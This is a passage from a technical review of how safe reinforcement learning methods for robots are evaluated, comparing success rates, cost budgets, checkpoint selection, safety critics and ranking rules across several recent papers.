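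*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) counts solved runs instead. Its method hands control to a pretrained recovery controller whenever a walking robot leaves a region around its normal posture. A run counts as solved when its average reward reaches a fixed threshold and stays there for a set period. For each solved run, the paper also counts the falls before that point and reports the interquartile mean of these counts.

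| Robot | Runs solved by SafeExplorer | Falls before success |
|---|---|---|
| Go1, a four-legged robot | 10 of 10 | 154 |
| Ant | 10 of 10 | 24 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 of 10 | 27 |

None of the five competing methods solved Ant in any run. On HalfCheetah, a competing method called Safe Legged solved five runs and SafeExplorer solved three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Safe Legged fell 80 to 698 times in each run it solved, compared with 11 to 47 times for SafeExplorer.

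The two columns need to be read together because the last one leaves out unsolved runs, where falls before success can't be counted. Daneshmand and colleagues considered using the total number of falls for each unsolved run, but then a robot that never learned to walk and never fell would have had the best score.

The solved count is a success rate across runs based on reward alone, so falls do not affect it. On Ant, SafeExplorer fell an average of 866 times during training, excluding 17,723 falls while the recovery controller was learning. Without those falls, PPO fell 43 times as often as SafeExplorer. If they are counted against a single run, PPO fell only twice as often. Reusing the controller in many runs would restore much of the difference.

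Daneshmand and colleagues also give an example of a narrow interval that describes only one policy. In one Ant run, the recovery controller prevented a fall in 91.3% of 16,366 interventions, with a 95% interval of about half a percentage point either way. They point out that the interval reflects variation between interventions in that run, not between seeds.

### Which checkpoint gets the score

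A training run produces a series of policies, and researchers save some of them as checkpoints. The reported success rate depends on which checkpoint they test. This matters especially for Lagrangian methods, whose cost can swing above and below its limit during training. OmniSafe's documentation shows large swings for PPO-Lagrangian and much smaller extremes for a version that uses the PID update of Stooke and colleagues. The plots omit points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the true extremes may be larger.

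Suppose a policy meets the safety standard at six of ten checkpoints, in no particular order. If a researcher always reports the final checkpoint, about 60% of such runs will pass, while all of them will pass if the researcher reports the safest checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward may lower the pass rate, because reward and cost often rise together and the policy may have earned that reward by exceeding the cost budget.

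Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also favors lucky ones. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and each gets ten test episodes, there is a 90% chance that at least one scores 100%. To reduce this risk, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) first tested some agents on 100 fixed starting conditions at every checkpoint. Fifty were enough to distinguish typical improvements from chance, so it used 50 from then on.

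Testing each checkpoint on more episodes makes a lucky choice less likely, but the highest score is still biased upward. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes corrects for this. Yun and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint using ten episodes and then tested it on 1,000, so a lucky choice could not inflate the final rate by much. Their results describe training followed by selection, so someone who used the last checkpoint instead might get worse results.

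Agarwal and colleagues found that reporting the maximum score from training instead of the final score can reverse a comparison between methods. The published scores for CURL, a method for learning Atari games, were maximums, while those for DER, an older method, were final scores. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, it did far better than CURL's published result.

*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* always reports the policy after 200,000 steps, so the researchers don't choose which checkpoint to report. Some selection remains because they tuned the method's settings on the same test episodes, although with different training seeds.

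Daneshmand and colleagues' rule that reward must stay above the threshold serves a similar purpose. Without it, a single noisy peak would count as success, and PPO would be credited with solving all ten Go1 runs instead of five.

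## Why a method succeeds every time on one task and fails on another

A change of task can affect a method's success rate more than a change of seed. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on variants of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Car robot. All eight reached the goal in every test episode on both Goal tasks. On the two Button tasks, their success rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

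Bethell and colleagues never define success formally, but they discuss it as reaching the goal, and their results show that it did not also require staying within the cost budget. On Goal2, a method that ignores cost succeeded in all ten episodes with a mean cost of 41.8, against a budget of 5. If success had required staying within the budget, the mean cost could not have exceeded 5.

Each rate comes from ten test episodes. The paper reports five training runs per method but not how the ten episodes were divided among the five policies. Even ten successes in ten independent episodes are compatible with a true rate of 74%. A gap between seven and ten successes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21 in Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of results), but a gap between zero and ten could not.

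In these variants, an episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or presses the right button, or after 1,000 steps, so success means completing the task once. Goal1 has nine hazards and Goal2 has twenty. Button1 has nine objects to avoid and Button2 has fourteen, including three wrong buttons in each.

### Success, reward and cost in the same ten episodes

The comparison covers DDPG, which ignores cost, and seven methods built on it. CPO limits predicted cost at each update. RCPO and PID-Lagrangian are Lagrangian methods, and PID-Lagrangian uses the faster multiplier update of Stooke and colleagues. SC adds an ordinary safety critic, and CSC adds one that deliberately overestimates cost. USC, the Uncertain Safety Critic, is Bethell and colleagues' own method, which they also tested without the refinement step, one of its two components. The table shows the results on the two Button tasks,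 each with a budget of 5.

| Method | Button1 success | Reward | Cost | Button2 success | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 90% | 5.36 | 71.4 | 100% | 9.09 | 31.3 |
| CPO | 100% | 6.22 | 43.7 | 100% | 7.73 | 47.3 |
| RCPO | 0% | −0.01 | 0.0 | 30% | −5.30 | 101.8 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 0% | 0.07 | 0.0 | 0% | 0.07 | 0.0 |
| SC | 50% | 2.63 | 0.0 | 0% | 0.11 | 0.0 |
| CSC | 70% | 3.96 | 7.9 | 80% | 6.33 | 14.1 |
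| USC without refinement | 100% | 7.65 | 22.2 | 100% | 9.59 | 24.0 |
| USC | 100% | 6.41 | 15.9 | 100% | 8.51 | 13.6 |

PID-Lagrangian had no cost on either task because it did not perform them. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the button, so a reward near zero means it made almost no progress. The same is true of RCPO on Button1 and SC on Button2. CPO pressed the right button every time but had a higher cost than any of the safety critics. RCPO did badly on every measure on Button2, where it usually failed and had the highest cost in the table.

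On the other tasks, every method succeeded 100% of the time except PID-Lagrangian, which succeeded 90% of the time on FetchReach. In that task, a robot arm moves its tip to a target and incurs cost for moving too fast or jerkily. HalfCheetah has a speed limit but no goal, so it has no success rate. The table gives reward and then cost for each task.

| Method | Goal1 (budget 1) | Goal2 (budget 5) | FetchReach (budget 5) | HalfCheetah (budget 0.1) |
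|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 7.90 / 3.1 | 9.13 / 41.8 | 4.74 / 3.09 | 9.24 / 69.8 |
| CPO | 6.76 / 7.8 | 8.04 / 21.5 | 4.80 / 2.80 | 6.57 / 10.9 |
| RCPO | 6.74 / 2.4 | 8.02 / 33.2 | 4.72 / 2.53 | 9.48 / 0.8 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 6.50 / 4.6 | 8.73 / 25.1 | 3.68 / 2.61 | 5.21 / 0.2 |
| SC | 7.57 / 4.8 | 11.48 / 31.2 | 4.81 / 3.12 | 6.91 / 0.5 |
| CSC | 7.21 / 2.0 | 9.44 / 27.0 | 4.78 / 2.98 | 8.66 / 16.0 |
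| USC without refinement | 5.79 / 2.6 | 9.38 / 26.3 | 4.78 / 2.97 | 5.74 / 0.6 |
| USC | 7.19 / 0.7 | 9.48 / 20.3 | 4.78 / 2.45 | 5.44 / 0.2 |

If the test costs are taken at face value, every method exceeded the budget on Goal2, and every method that succeeded more than half the time on a Button task exceeded the budget on that task. But the test costs may be on a different scale from the budgets. The paper gives a cost of 0.2 for each contact with a hazard. At that rate, many of the ten-episode totals should include fractions, but every total on the Goal and Button tasks is a whole number, as if each contact had cost 1. Mean costs during training on Goal2 were between 4.9 and 5.7, about a fifth of the test costs.

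If the test costs are counts of contacts, they must be multiplied by 0.2 before they can be compared with the budget. USC's mean cost would then be 4.1 on Goal2, which is within the budget, and 3.2 and 2.7 on the Button tasks. DDPG's cost on Goal2 would be 8.4, still over the budget. The conversion doesn't change the order of the methods, but with it USC stays within the budget on all four driving tasks, and without it USC exceeds the budget on three of them.

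On Goal1, the published cost over ten episodes was 0.70 ± 2.10 for USC and 2.00 ± 6.00 for CSC. Ten nonnegative numbers have a standard deviation of three times their mean only if nine are zero, so USC had one episode with a cost of 7 and CSC had one with a cost of 20. Both episodes exceeded the budget on either scale, so the two methods had the same safe success rate of 90%, although CSC's mean cost was nearly three times as high.

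On Button1, SC had no cost in any episode and pressed the right button in half of them, so its safe success rate was 50%. USC succeeded in all ten episodes, with a mean cost of 15.9 ± 28.40. If the budget of 5 is on the same scale as these costs, and the costs are whole numbers, between two and nine episodes could have exceeded it, so USC's safe success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. If the costs are counts of contacts, the budget corresponds to 25 contacts, and between one and three episodes exceeded it, for a safe success rate of 70% to 90%. USC was clearly ahead of SC in these episodes only if the costs are counts of contacts.

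### How much the budget asked the robot to change

Part of the difference between the Goal and Button tasks comes from the budgets. DDPG's mean cost during training, which is on the same scale as the budget, shows how much cost an agent incurs when it doesn't try to avoid any.

| Task | Budget | DDPG's mean training cost | Reduction needed to meet the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1 | 1 | 1.05 | 5% |
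| Goal2 | 5 | 5.36 | 7% |
| Button1 | 5 | 9.50 | 47% |
| Button2 | 5 | 10.30 | 51% |

On the Goal tasks, an agent that ignored cost was already close to the budget, so the Lagrangian penalty probably stayed small and hardly interfered with learning to reach the goal. On the Button tasks, the agent had to halve its cost to meet the budget. The perfect success rates on Goal1 and Goal2 are therefore weak evidence that a method can perform a task under a demanding constraint. FetchReach is even weaker evidence because DDPG's test cost of 3.09 was well within the budget of 5.

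On the Button tasks, some methods coped with the reduction and others stopped moving. The size of the reduction doesn't explain this difference, which Bethell and colleagues attribute to the safety critic.

### How a safety critic can stop a robot from moving

In a method with a safety critic and a multiplier λ, the policy learns to choose actions for which estimated future reward minus λ times estimated future cost is high. In the invented example below, λ is 0.5 and there is a hazard between a robot and its goal. The example shows what the robot would do with four different critics.

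| Action | Future reward | Cost, accurate critic | Cost, low estimates | Cost, flat estimates | Cost, high estimates for movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the hazard | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Drive round it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Best action | | Round | Through | Through | Stay |

With the accurate critic, the detour scores 2, staying put scores 0 and the direct route scores −2. If the critic underestimates the hazard, the direct route scores 2.5 and the robot takes it. If the critic predicts the same high cost for every action, the cost doesn't affect the ranking, so the robot again takes the direct route. The robot stays put only if the critic predicts high costs for moving but not for staying put.

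A large multiplier amplifies small errors in predicted cost. Suppose the critic is accurate except that it predicts a cost of 0.3 for the detour, whose true cost is 0. At λ = 0.5, the error reduces the detour's score from 2 to 1.85, which doesn't change the best action. At λ = 10, it reduces the score to −1, and staying put becomes the best action. The multiplier falls again once the robot stops incurring cost, but by then the policy may have lost the ability to reach the goal.

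Bethell and colleagues found similar failures in real critics. SC underestimated the danger at the edges of hazards, while CSC predicted high costs almost everywhere, so the policy had little information about which direction was safer. They also argue that with a large multiplier, a critic can mark nearly every action as unsafe.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the conservative safety critic (CSC). Training raises the critic's risk estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in stored experience. Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 possible actions and takes one whose estimated risk is low enough, or the least risky one if none qualifies. On five simulated robot tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues reported competitive task performance and up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures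 than earlier methods. In their setting, a failure ends the episode, so the critic predicts the probability of a single event. On the Button tasks, it must predict a sum over many possible contacts, which may be harder, so CSC's weaker results there don't contradict the original ones.

USC overestimates cost mainly where the critic has little relevant experience. For each stored action in a training batch, it calculates an uncertainty score

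$$u=g^{\top}\Big(\sum_{i} g_i g_i^{\top}+\delta I\Big)^{-1} g ,$$

where g describes how the predicted cost of that action would change with each of the critic's parameters, the gᵢ describe the same for every action in the batch, and δI is a tiny term that keeps the calculation stable. The score is low when many actions in the batch depend on the same parameters in the same way. If all 64 actions in a batch have the same g, each has a score of about 1/64. An action that depends on a parameter no other action uses has a score of about 1.

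The strength of the overestimate is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. That gives 0.016 for an action like the other 63 and 0.69 for the isolated one, so predicted costs are pushed up about 45 times as strongly where there is little experience. Bethell and colleagues' formula has the opposite sign from that of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, and minimising it as printed would lower the estimates for untried actions. In the text, Bethell and colleagues describe raising those estimates, which is probably what they intended.

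The refinement step then moves the cost estimates of the most uncertain actions in the batch towards a weighted average of the costs of similar stored actions, giving the closest ones the most weight. If one neighbour had a cost of 0 and another, three times as far away, had a cost of 0.2, the target would be 0.05. A limit on how far the estimates can move in one update reduces the damage from a bad target. When the agent is about to take an action with a predicted cost above 0.3, equivalent to one and a half contacts, USC also considers random variations of the action and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost.

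USC pressed the right button in every test with or without refinement, so refinement was not necessary for success. It did reduce cost, from 22.2 to 15.9 on Button1 and from 24.0 to 13.6 on Button2. Both versions weight the overestimate differently than CSC does, so the comparison fits Bethell and colleagues' explanation. But CSC's success rates of 70% and 80%, from ten episodes each, are too close to 100% to confirm it.

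Their most direct evidence comes from comparing predicted costs with the true positions of the hazards on Goal2, where all three methods succeeded every time. The policy uses the slope of the predictions to choose which way to turn, and the error in that slope was 0.10 for USC, 0.58 for SC and 1.95 for CSC. CSC had the largest error but still reached the goal in all ten episodes, so inaccurate predictions about the hazards do not by themselves prevent success. A similar comparison on the Button tasks would be more informative.

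The training records show that some agents lost an ability they once had. On Button2, SC's running total of successes levelled off after about 1,000 episodes, while USC's kept rising. On Button1, PID-Lagrangian's mean reward was 2.49 over training but only 0.07 in the final tests. Growing pressure to avoid cost may have made agents abandon behaviour that worked, although a few training runs that never learned could also have lowered the final result.

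One USC training run took 20 hours on each Button task, compared with 12 for the other methods. Among the driving tasks, the main claim that USC reduces safety violations by about 40% fits only the Button tasks, where its mean training cost was 37% and 39% below DDPG's. On Goal2 the reduction was 6%. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim in a short conference version of *Safe But Not Sorry* but omit the success rates and test costs.

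### Safe goals in one, two and three rooms

Making one task gradually harder helps show where methods begin to fail. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) does this with a simple maze of one, two or three rooms. The agent moves up, down, left or right by steps of slightly random length. Every step gives a reward of −0.01, reaching the goal gives 1 and ends the episode, and each step in a forbidden area adds a cost of 1. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, although the agent can reach the goal in fewer than 100. The cost budget is 5, and each method had ten training runs of 500,000 steps.

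Girstl and colleagues measured the safe goal count, the number of training episodes in which the agent reached the goal within the budget. This is the numerator of the safe success rate, $\sum_{i} G_iB_i$, applied to training instead of testing. An agent cannot raise the count by standing still or by taking a short cut through a forbidden area. The count favours fast agents, since an agent that finishes in 20 steps can fit 25,000 episodes into 500,000 steps, while one that takes 100 can fit only 5,000. Girstl and colleagues therefore also report a safe goal rate, smoothed over the most recent 20,000 steps.

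The table gives the mean counts for six of the methods. The two PID methods use the multiplier update of Stooke and colleagues. Girstl and colleagues developed SafeDSR and built the simpler SafeDQN for comparison.

| Method | One room, goals | Safe goals | Two rooms, goals | Safe goals | Three rooms, goals | Safe goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25,727 | 1,094 | 8,856 | 5.2 | 2,423 | 0.1 |
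| PPO-PID | 7,308 | 5,435 | 23 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,868 | 6,035 | 20 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 0 |
| CPO | 7,735 | 2,753 | 43 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 0 |
| SafeDQN | 15,933 | 8,139 | 1,756 | 469 | 588 | 2.8 |
| SafeDSR | 6,632 | 3,807 | 3,534 | 2,147 | 1,247 | 645 |

A researcher who had tested only one room would have recommended a PID method, because the PID methods ended with safe goal rates of over 80% there, ahead of SafeDSR and SafeDQN at about 70%. In two rooms, the PID methods almost never reached the goal. Only SafeDSR had a safe goal rate above 60% in two rooms and above 30% in three.

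The budget of 5 was stricter in the larger maze. PPO-Lagrangian took a fairly direct route, which had a cost of about 18 at the end of training in one room and 35 in two. The budget was therefore more than a quarter of that route's cost in one room but only a seventh in two.

SafeDSR had mixed results in three rooms. Its mean cost at the end of training was 26, although a few bad runs account for much of that. The interquartile mean was 5.8, still slightly over the budget. Its safe goal count also varied widely between runs, with a mean of 645 and a standard deviation of 430. SafeDSR and SafeDQN still choose a random action a quarter of the time at the end of training, so their final policies might be safer without this randomness.

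### Blocked exploration and the multiplier

Girstl and colleagues suspect that many of the methods failed because their agents stopped exploring. Plots of the agents' movements in two rooms show the PPO-PID agents stuck in the corners, apparently because they had overreacted to the forbidden areas. An agent that learns to avoid these areas before it finds a way around them never collects the reward that would teach it to take that route.

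Runs without costs support this explanation. In three rooms, TRPO-PID reached the goal 4,885 times without costs and 5.4 times with them, so distance alone was not the obstacle. In two rooms with costs, its final cost was zero and its final return was −10, which is what an agent gets for taking 1,000 steps without reaching the goal.

Comparing the two versions of PPO helps separate the effect of exploration from that of the multiplier. Without costs, they performed identically and reached the goal 11,707 times in two rooms. With costs, PPO-Lagrangian still reached it 8,856 times but exceeded the budget almost every time, while PPO-PID reached it only 23 times. How the multiplier changed determined how each version failed, but neither learned to go round the forbidden areas.

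A multiplier can also overcorrect because it can rise much faster than it falls. In SafeDSR and SafeDQN, an episode that exceeds the cost budget raises the multiplier by 0.001 times the excess, with no limit on the increase. An episode under budget lowers it by at most 0.005, because the budget is 5 and cost cannot be negative. An episode with a cost of 305 raises the multiplier by 0.3, and reversing that takes 60 episodes with no cost. If the agent stands still for 1,000 steps in each of them, that takes 60,000 steps, or 12% of training.

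Girstl and colleagues tried delaying the start of the multiplier updates in four Lagrangian methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, and training the methods for five times as long. Neither remedy made much difference to the existing methods. Girstl and colleagues did not report delaying the updates in the PID methods, where early overreaction seems the most likely cause of failure.

SafeDQN takes random actions as often as SafeDSR but had less than a quarter as many safe goals in two rooms, so exploration doesn't fully explain the gap either. The difference comes from what each method learns. SafeDQN learns a single value for each action, reward minus λ times cost, so all its estimates become outdated whenever λ changes. SafeDSR separately learns where each action is likely to lead and how much reward and cost are there. It applies λ only when it chooses an action, so it can adjust to a new λ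 immediately. With more training, SafeDQN reached a much higher safe goal rate in two rooms, as expected if its main problem was slow relearning.

The comparison favours SafeDSR in that Girstl and colleagues tuned it for this maze but ran the existing methods with OmniSafe's default settings, in an experimental version for discrete actions. They acknowledge that better settings might improve those methods.

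### Failures that safety does not explain

Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX results show that such settings can matter a lot, and that a safe method can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Of the four methods whose training they analysed, FOCOPS learned fastest on three of the easiest-level tasks but barely learned on three others. The table compares its final results with those of PPO and PPO-Lagrangian, with a budget of 25. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

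| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to goals among hazards | 36.6 / 100.4 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 37.2 / 25.1 |
| Push a block to a goal | 64.5 / 227.7 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 64.3 / 24.4 |
| Reach a target with a two-part arm | 205.9 / 84.8 | 100.2 / 23.9 | 149.4 / 24.6 |
| Walk on six legs, two feet restricted | 16.8 / 59.5 | 15.5 / 9.6 | 0.4 / 1.6 |
| Walk on two legs past hazards | 8,262 / 15.0 | 8,974 / 16.6 | 877 / 6.2 |
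| Humanoid with a speed limit | 5,376 / 1,153 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 228 / 3.1 |

On the block-pushing task, FOCOPS earned almost as much reward as unconstrained PPO with about a ninth of the safety cost, which suggests that a large cost reduction doesn't always make a task too difficult. On the two-legged walking task, PPO stayed within the cost limit even without a constraint, so reward and safety didn't conflict, but FOCOPS earned only about a tenth of PPO's reward. A dangerous route or a strict cost limit can't explain that gap. The more likely cause is the way FOCOPS updates its policy, or the settings used for that robot.

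Tomilin and colleagues tested different settings on three tasks. PPO has a parameter called the clip that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 on the block-pushing task raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25.3 to 81.2 and PPO-PID's from 31.4 to 81.4, with costs still close to 25. Both then outperformed FOCOPS, which had beaten them with the original settings. Changing how fast PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier adapts had a much smaller effect: rewards were between 23.7 and 39.4 for rates that differed by a factor of ten.

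A method may thus seem weak on one task because a setting for ordinary learning is unsuitable, even if its safety mechanism works well. But this test covered only the three tasks on which FOCOPS already did well, so we don't know whether better settings would fix its failures on the walking tasks.

Tomilin and colleagues also tried to overcome blocked exploration on the hardest level of four tasks. They had agents either practise on easier levels first or start from a policy that PPO had trained without any constraint. Both approaches improved results on the two-legged walking task, where agents trained only on the hardest level had been too cautious and left much of their budget unused. On the arm task, practice on easier levels helped every method except PPO-PID, but every method except FOCOPS exceeded the budget when it started from PPO's policy. Neither approach helped with driving to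 goals. Early caution therefore seems to block learning on some tasks, but it can't explain every failure.

### Hazards on the route and tasks with no safe route

A method may also fail because the task has no safe solution. A single policy that completes the task within the budget rules this out. In Girstl and colleagues' maze, SafeDSR found safe routes with one, two and three rooms, so the other methods missed a solution that existed. On Bethell and colleagues' Button1, SC pressed the right button five times without any cost, so at least those five layouts had a safe route, though other random layouts may not.

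The cause of failure is less clear on the hardest six-legged walking task in CRAX. The robot incurs cost whenever one of four restricted feet touches the ground, which leaves only the middle pair to walk on. PPO earned a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 135.9. Five constrained methods stayed well within the cost budget of 25, but none earned a reward above 0.1. Perhaps no safe way of walking exists, and standing still may be close to the best policy the constraint allows. Or a safe way may exist that nobody has found. Repeating the same training with more seeds would not distinguish between these possibilities, but a successful policy, even one designed by hand, would show that safe walking is possible.

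If safe routes exist but pass close to hazards, a method must predict costs accurately and steer precisely. The number of hazards is a poor guide to how difficult this is. In Bethell and colleagues' experiments, Goal2 has more than twice as many hazards as Button1, but every method completed it. Tetteh and Fleming's erratic results with different numbers of hazards also suggest this.

This might be because the robot in the Button tasks has to touch one button to succeed, while touching any other incurs cost. A critic that doesn't distinguish well between the buttons could predict a high cost for approaching any of them, including the right one. Bethell and colleagues did not test this explanation. A researcher could do so by removing the cost of pressing a wrong button and lowering the budget so that the robot still has to halve its cost. If PID-Lagrangian and SC then began to press the right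 button, the wrong buttons would be the likely cause. If they continued to stand still, the strict budget would be the better explanation.

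## Whether one number can stand for both success and safety

Readers who have to choose between methods would like a single figure to compare. The safe success rate is the obvious candidate, and Girstl and colleagues recommend their versions of it because researchers then don't have to weigh reward against cost. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Users deal with individual episodes, not with averages over many.
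2. An episode is acceptable only if the agent both reaches the goal and stays within the budget.
3. Separate averages for success and safety don't show how often both happen in the same episode.
4. Researchers should therefore report how often both happen.

The first two premises hold only for some tasks. Even where all three hold, they support reporting the joint rate, but not reporting it alone.

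### Costs that add up across episodes

A good average over many journeys doesn't help a passenger whose self-driving car crashes. But some costs add up across episodes, and for those the total matters. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept limits on average cost for wear and for the use of resources such as battery charge.

Suppose each delivery has a one in ten chance of wearing a robot's tyres by 100 units and otherwise causes no wear. A fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries can expect 10,000 units of wear, give or take about 950. The total would also be 10,000 if every delivery caused 10 units. With a budget of 25 units per delivery, the within-budget rate is 90% in the first case and 100% in the second, but the owner buys about the same number of tyres in both. To estimate that number, the owner needs the mean wear per delivery.

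A regulator who counts crashes across a fleet also needs an average. Because a crash either happens or doesn't, that average is the violation rate, so the passenger and the regulator can use the same figure for crashes.

### Where the thresholds come from

The second premise reduces graded outcomes to a yes or no. Measures of severity can restore the lost information about harm, but success is often graded too. In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) trained a simulated car that reached 18.65 goals per episode on a version of CarGoal1 with a fixed layout. If success required only one goal, a car that stopped after the first would get the same credit.

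The choice of cost budget is harder to defend. The usual value of 25 is a convention, and Girstl and colleagues used 5. Wagner and colleagues argue that no positive budget is acceptable when any violation is a catastrophe. They also found that the cost of the violations an agent needed to make to learn ranged from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on the velocity tasks. They see a positive budget as a training setting that researchers tune, so they require zero cost.

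A budget of zero still leaves some conventions in place. In the velocity tasks, "zero cost" means only that the robot never exceeded a speed limit the benchmark's designers chose. But where the cost signal marks a real injury or a broken machine, a budget of zero is easier to justify than one of 25.

The cost budget used for scoring should also match the one used for training. Wagner and colleagues trained CPO with a budget of 0 and then with a budget of 15. When the task was to drive a car in a circle without leaving a safe area, the share of episodes with no cost fell from 99% to 54%. When the task was to keep a swimming robot below a speed limit, it fell from 99% to 0.1%. The agents trained with the larger budget may have stayed within it, but a score based on zero cost would count any episode with a cost as a failure.

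### Idle failures and unsafe failures

The third premise is true of mean return and mean cost, but it matters less when a paper reports both the goal rate and the within-budget rate and one of them is close to 100%.

A safe success rate of 60% doesn't show whether the other 40% of episodes were unsafe, unsuccessful or both. The table breaks down the episodes of four invented agents by each combination of success and safety.

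| Agent | Goal reached, within budget | Goal reached, over budget | Goal missed, within budget | Goal missed, over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motionless | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reckless | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hesitant | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Careless | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The motionless agent has zero cost and the reckless one has a perfect goal rate, but both have a safe success rate of zero. The hesitant and careless agents also tie, at 60%. Suppose a safe success is worth 1, an idle failure is worth 0 and an episode over budget is worth −10. The hesitant agent then averages 0.6 per episode, the motionless one 0 and the careless one −3.4. A reader who values these outcomes differently can redo the calculation with the same four percentages, but the safe success rate alone doesn't give enough information to do so.

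Wagner and colleagues' results include agents that were safe but earned little reward and agents that earned high reward but were unsafe. On the hopper's speed-limit task, C-TRPO, a relative of CPO, had no cost in nearly every episode but earned a return of only 4.2, while their own method was equally safe and earned 860. On CarGoal2, CUP, another method that builds on CPO, had the highest return of the eleven methods (6.1), but its mean cost was 110 and only 15% of its episodes were free of cost. In their videos of CarGoal2, C-TRPO's car avoided the area with the goals and hazards, while CUP's car drove through the hazards to collect reward.

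Standing still can endanger people, as when a car stops in a motorway lane. The within-budget rate is meaningful only if the cost signal includes that danger.

### How papers rank methods

Most papers rank methods by some combination of reward and cost instead of a safe success rate. Li and colleagues mark the highest reward among methods whose mean cost is within the budget of 25, and count the tasks on which each method meets the budget. They compared four other methods with their own, SSM, which pursues reward only where a safety critic predicts safety. The comparison used two speed-limit tasks, with five training runs each.

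| Method | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAC | 75 ± 57 | 14.5 ± 28.4 | 5,014 ± 3,781 | 391.7 ± 536.3 | 1 of 2 |
| ALGD | 49 ± 4 | 6.5 ± 2.4 | 2,695 ± 99 | 42.0 ± 39.7 | 1 of 2 |
| SSM | 45 ± 6 | 0.5 ± 0.4 | 2,754 ± 13 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 2 of 2 |
| RESPO | 37 ± 1 | 8.4 ± 1.3 | 2,323 ± 323 | 8.4 ± 3.9 | 2 of 2 |
| CAL | 31 ± 7 | 27.9 ± 21.3 | 2,631 ± 107 | 28.3 ± 12.5 | 0 of 2 |

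On Swimmer, RAC has the highest reward of the methods whose mean cost is within budget, but one of its five policies exceeded the budget. The five costs have a mean of 14.5 and a standard deviation of 28.4. Since costs can't be negative, exactly one must be above the budget of 25, and it must be about 65 or more. That policy broke the speed limit far more often than the budget allows, but the other four brought the mean below the budget.

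The number of tasks on which a method stays within the safety budget doesn't show how large its violations are. CAL exceeded the budget by about three unsafe steps per episode on each task and scores 0 of 2. RAC scores 1 of 2, even though it exceeded the budget by 367 steps on HalfCheetah, where two of its five policies were speeding almost all the time. The count also doesn't measure task performance, so a motionless robot would score 2 of 2.

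Wagner and colleagues use two measures. Safety probability is the share of episodes with zero cost. Safe reward is the mean return after every episode with any cost has had its return replaced by zero:

$$\text{safe reward}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i Z_i ,$$

where Uᵢ is the return of episode i, and Zᵢ is 1 if the episode had no cost and 0 otherwise. This resembles a safe success rate with a budget of zero, except that it credits each safe episode with its return instead of a 1.

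Safe reward can favor unsafe agents when returns are negative. An agent that earns −2 in every episode has a safe reward of −2 if it is always safe, but −1 if it breaks the rules in half of them. To avoid rewarding such agents, Wagner and colleagues compare safe reward only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%, and safety probability only among methods with a positive safe reward.

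The invented results below show how much the choice of rule matters. Five methods each run 100 test episodes on one task with a budget of 25. An agent reaches the goal whenever its return is above zero. The last column shows on how many of four tasks, including this one, each method stayed within budget.

| Method | Episodes | Mean return | Mean cost | Safe reward | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
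| Fast | 100 with return 20, cost 80 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven | 45 with return 16, cost 0; 55 with return 16, cost 40 | 16 | 22 | 7.2 | 2 |
| Steady | 100 with return 12, cost 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Careful | 80 with return 8, cost 0; 10 with return 8, cost 50; 10 with return 0, cost 0 | 7.2 | 5 | 6.4 | 3 |
| Idle | 100 with return 0, cost 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each method comes first under at least one rule.

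| Ranking rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Highest mean return | Fast (20) |
| Highest mean return among methods with mean cost within budget | Uneven (16) |
| Most tasks within budget | Idle (4 of 4) |
| Highest safety probability | Idle (100%) |
| Highest safe reward | Uneven (7.2) |
| Highest safe reward, if safety probability is at least 50% | Careful (6.4) |
| Highest safety probability, if safe reward is positive | Careful (90%) |
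| Highest safe success rate with a budget of 25 | Steady (100%) |

Steady has the highest safe success rate, but its safe reward is zero because every episode has a small cost. It is the best choice if a cost of 10 is harmless, but one of the worst if any cost represents an injury.

Wagner and colleagues' results on PointGoal2 are just as sensitive to the rule. They trained every method for 20 million steps with five seeds, and gave the existing methods a budget of zero. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction, here 75%, which leaves some freedom to improve reward.

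| Method | Return | Mean cost | Safe reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.95 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 2.2 | 34% |
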